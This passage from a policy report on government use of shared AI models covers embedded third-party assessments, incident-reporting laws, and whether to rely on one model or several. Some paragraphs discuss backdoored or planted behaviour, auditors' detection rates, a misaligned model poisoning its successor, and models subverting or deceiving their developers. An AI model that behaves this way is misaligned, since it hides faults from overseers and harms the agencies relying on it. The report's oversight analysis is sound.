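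Even a national legislature may not get to see that information. On 27 November the chair of the British Parliament's business and technology committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in a related METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted version because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (White, 2026). She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. These voluntary arrangements do not entitle a government to more information, but a government buying a model could demand it in the contract.

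OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Their terms vary:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
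| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves those staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

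Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than what he promised. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Government customers might therefore not hear quickly if an employee warned Apollo about tampering.

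Access to the training process is still valuable because tampering can happen there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, such as a misaligned model poisoning its successor. Lamerton and Roger's experiments support this, since auditors did better when they could examine the training data.

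A clean inspection result is more reassuring when the inspection method is better at detecting planted behaviour. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing such behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found it at best 17% of the time by questioning models, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance only to 4.2%. One scanner that examines model weights detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. An embedded inspector could run such a scan on a closed model if the vendor allows it.

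The inspections now under way mostly concern a different danger, that a model might deceive or resist its own developer. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods even for this purpose, so it is too early to talk of auditing compliance. The announced projects also do not examine an agency's own instructions and permissions, or test whether an attack that works on one company's model also works on another's.

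An inspector can become a shared weakness. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covered Google and Meta. A method that misses a fault in one model may miss it in all of them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. If inspectors work on the AI company's premises and use its equipment, this risk is lower, but the company can control their working conditions.

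Inspection can protect secrecy and correct operation if inspectors find a weakness before an attacker does. It does almost nothing to protect continuity of service, because inspectors can't keep a model running or stop a vendor from withdrawing it.

### Emergency orders and incident reports

CISA could order civilian agencies, though not the Pentagon, to disconnect a compromised model, as it did with Orion. The order would stop further theft and tampering, but any agency without a backup would lose service. For a hosted model, the vendor might act first by replacing the faulty version for all its customers.

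The Air Force workshop wanted a view of the health of the whole network, so that defenders could recognise an outbreak early. Agencies using shared models could similarly report suspicious model behaviour to one office. A strange answer may look like an ordinary mistake to a single agency, but the office would have reason to investigate if five agencies reported the same answer.

State laws now require the companies to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). CISA, by contrast, gave agencies until noon the next day to confirm that they had disconnected Orion. An agent that reads 200 outside emails a day would read 600 within New York's deadline and 3,000 within California's.

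California's SB 53 also leaves out much of what a federal customer would want to know. Companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may inform the federal government but does not have to. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole the weights of a model that agencies use and no one was killed or injured, the company would have no duty under this provision to report it. An ordinary outage would not count either.

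New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Federal agencies could fill these gaps by requiring vendors to notify them directly, within a day, of suspected theft or tampering. But a deadline doesn't help until someone discovers the problem, which took months in the case of Orion.

### One well-defended model or several

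The strongest argument for using one model is that a government can defend one much better than five. The government's few experts can learn one system thoroughly, inspectors can spend months examining how it was trained, and the developer can correct a flaw for every agency at once. A second model adds little protection if most attacks work on both. Collecting more data for one model may also correct mistakes that several models trained on the same data would share.

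If each of two models has a chance *p* of compromise in a year, and a successful attack on one has a chance *t* of working on the other, the chance of losing both is roughly *p* × *t*. A single model is safer against a total loss only if better defence brings its chance of compromise below that figure. With *p* at 5% and half of attacks transferring, the threshold is 2.5%. If the two models fail independently, *t* is also 5% and the threshold drops to 0.25%.

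A single model at 2% would be safer than the two models with 50% transfer, whether the government fears losing both or losing either one. But attackers would concentrate on it the attempts they now spread over several models, so the extra defence would have to more than offset the extra attacks.

The case for spreading use across several models is strongest where better defence cannot help. A well-protected model can still become unavailable because of an outage, a bankruptcy or a dispute between its vendor and the President. The government also cannot measure the chance of compromise well enough to know that it has reached 2%. If it trusts its one model too much, a failure harms every agency at once, and officials have no second model's answers to check against. Agencies with a working alternative can also refuse a vendor that won't explain its security.

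An agency can get most of these benefits by concentrating its experts on one model and keeping a second model tested but without access to its files. Agencies that can do each other's work can choose different main models. This protects service better than relying on one model everywhere, without giving attackers two ways into the same files. Where a leak would be worse than a long interruption, an agency may reasonably do without the second model.

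| Remedy | Precedent | Main benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one model's share | The 50% cap proposed in 2003 | Some agencies can keep working | Hard to measure, and does little for secrecy |
| Standby model | Removal of Claude in 2026 | Restores service | Attacks may transfer, and stolen data stay stolen |
| Isolation and least privilege | Firewalls that blocked Orion | Keeps secrets in and limits misuse | False answers still get through |
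| Standard configuration | Windows settings of 2007 | Fewer setup mistakes and better records | One bad setting affects everyone |
| Artificial diversity | Memory randomisation in Windows Vista | May stop an attack at some agencies | Versions of one model probably share weaknesses |
| Component lists and signed builds | Software rules after SolarWinds | Faster replacement and detection of swapped files | Miss poisoned training data |
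| Outside inspection | FedRAMP reviews | May find tampering during training | Redactions, and no check of an agency's own setup |
| Emergency orders and incident reports | CISA's Orion directive | Limit further damage | Depend on discovery, and disconnecting interrupts service |
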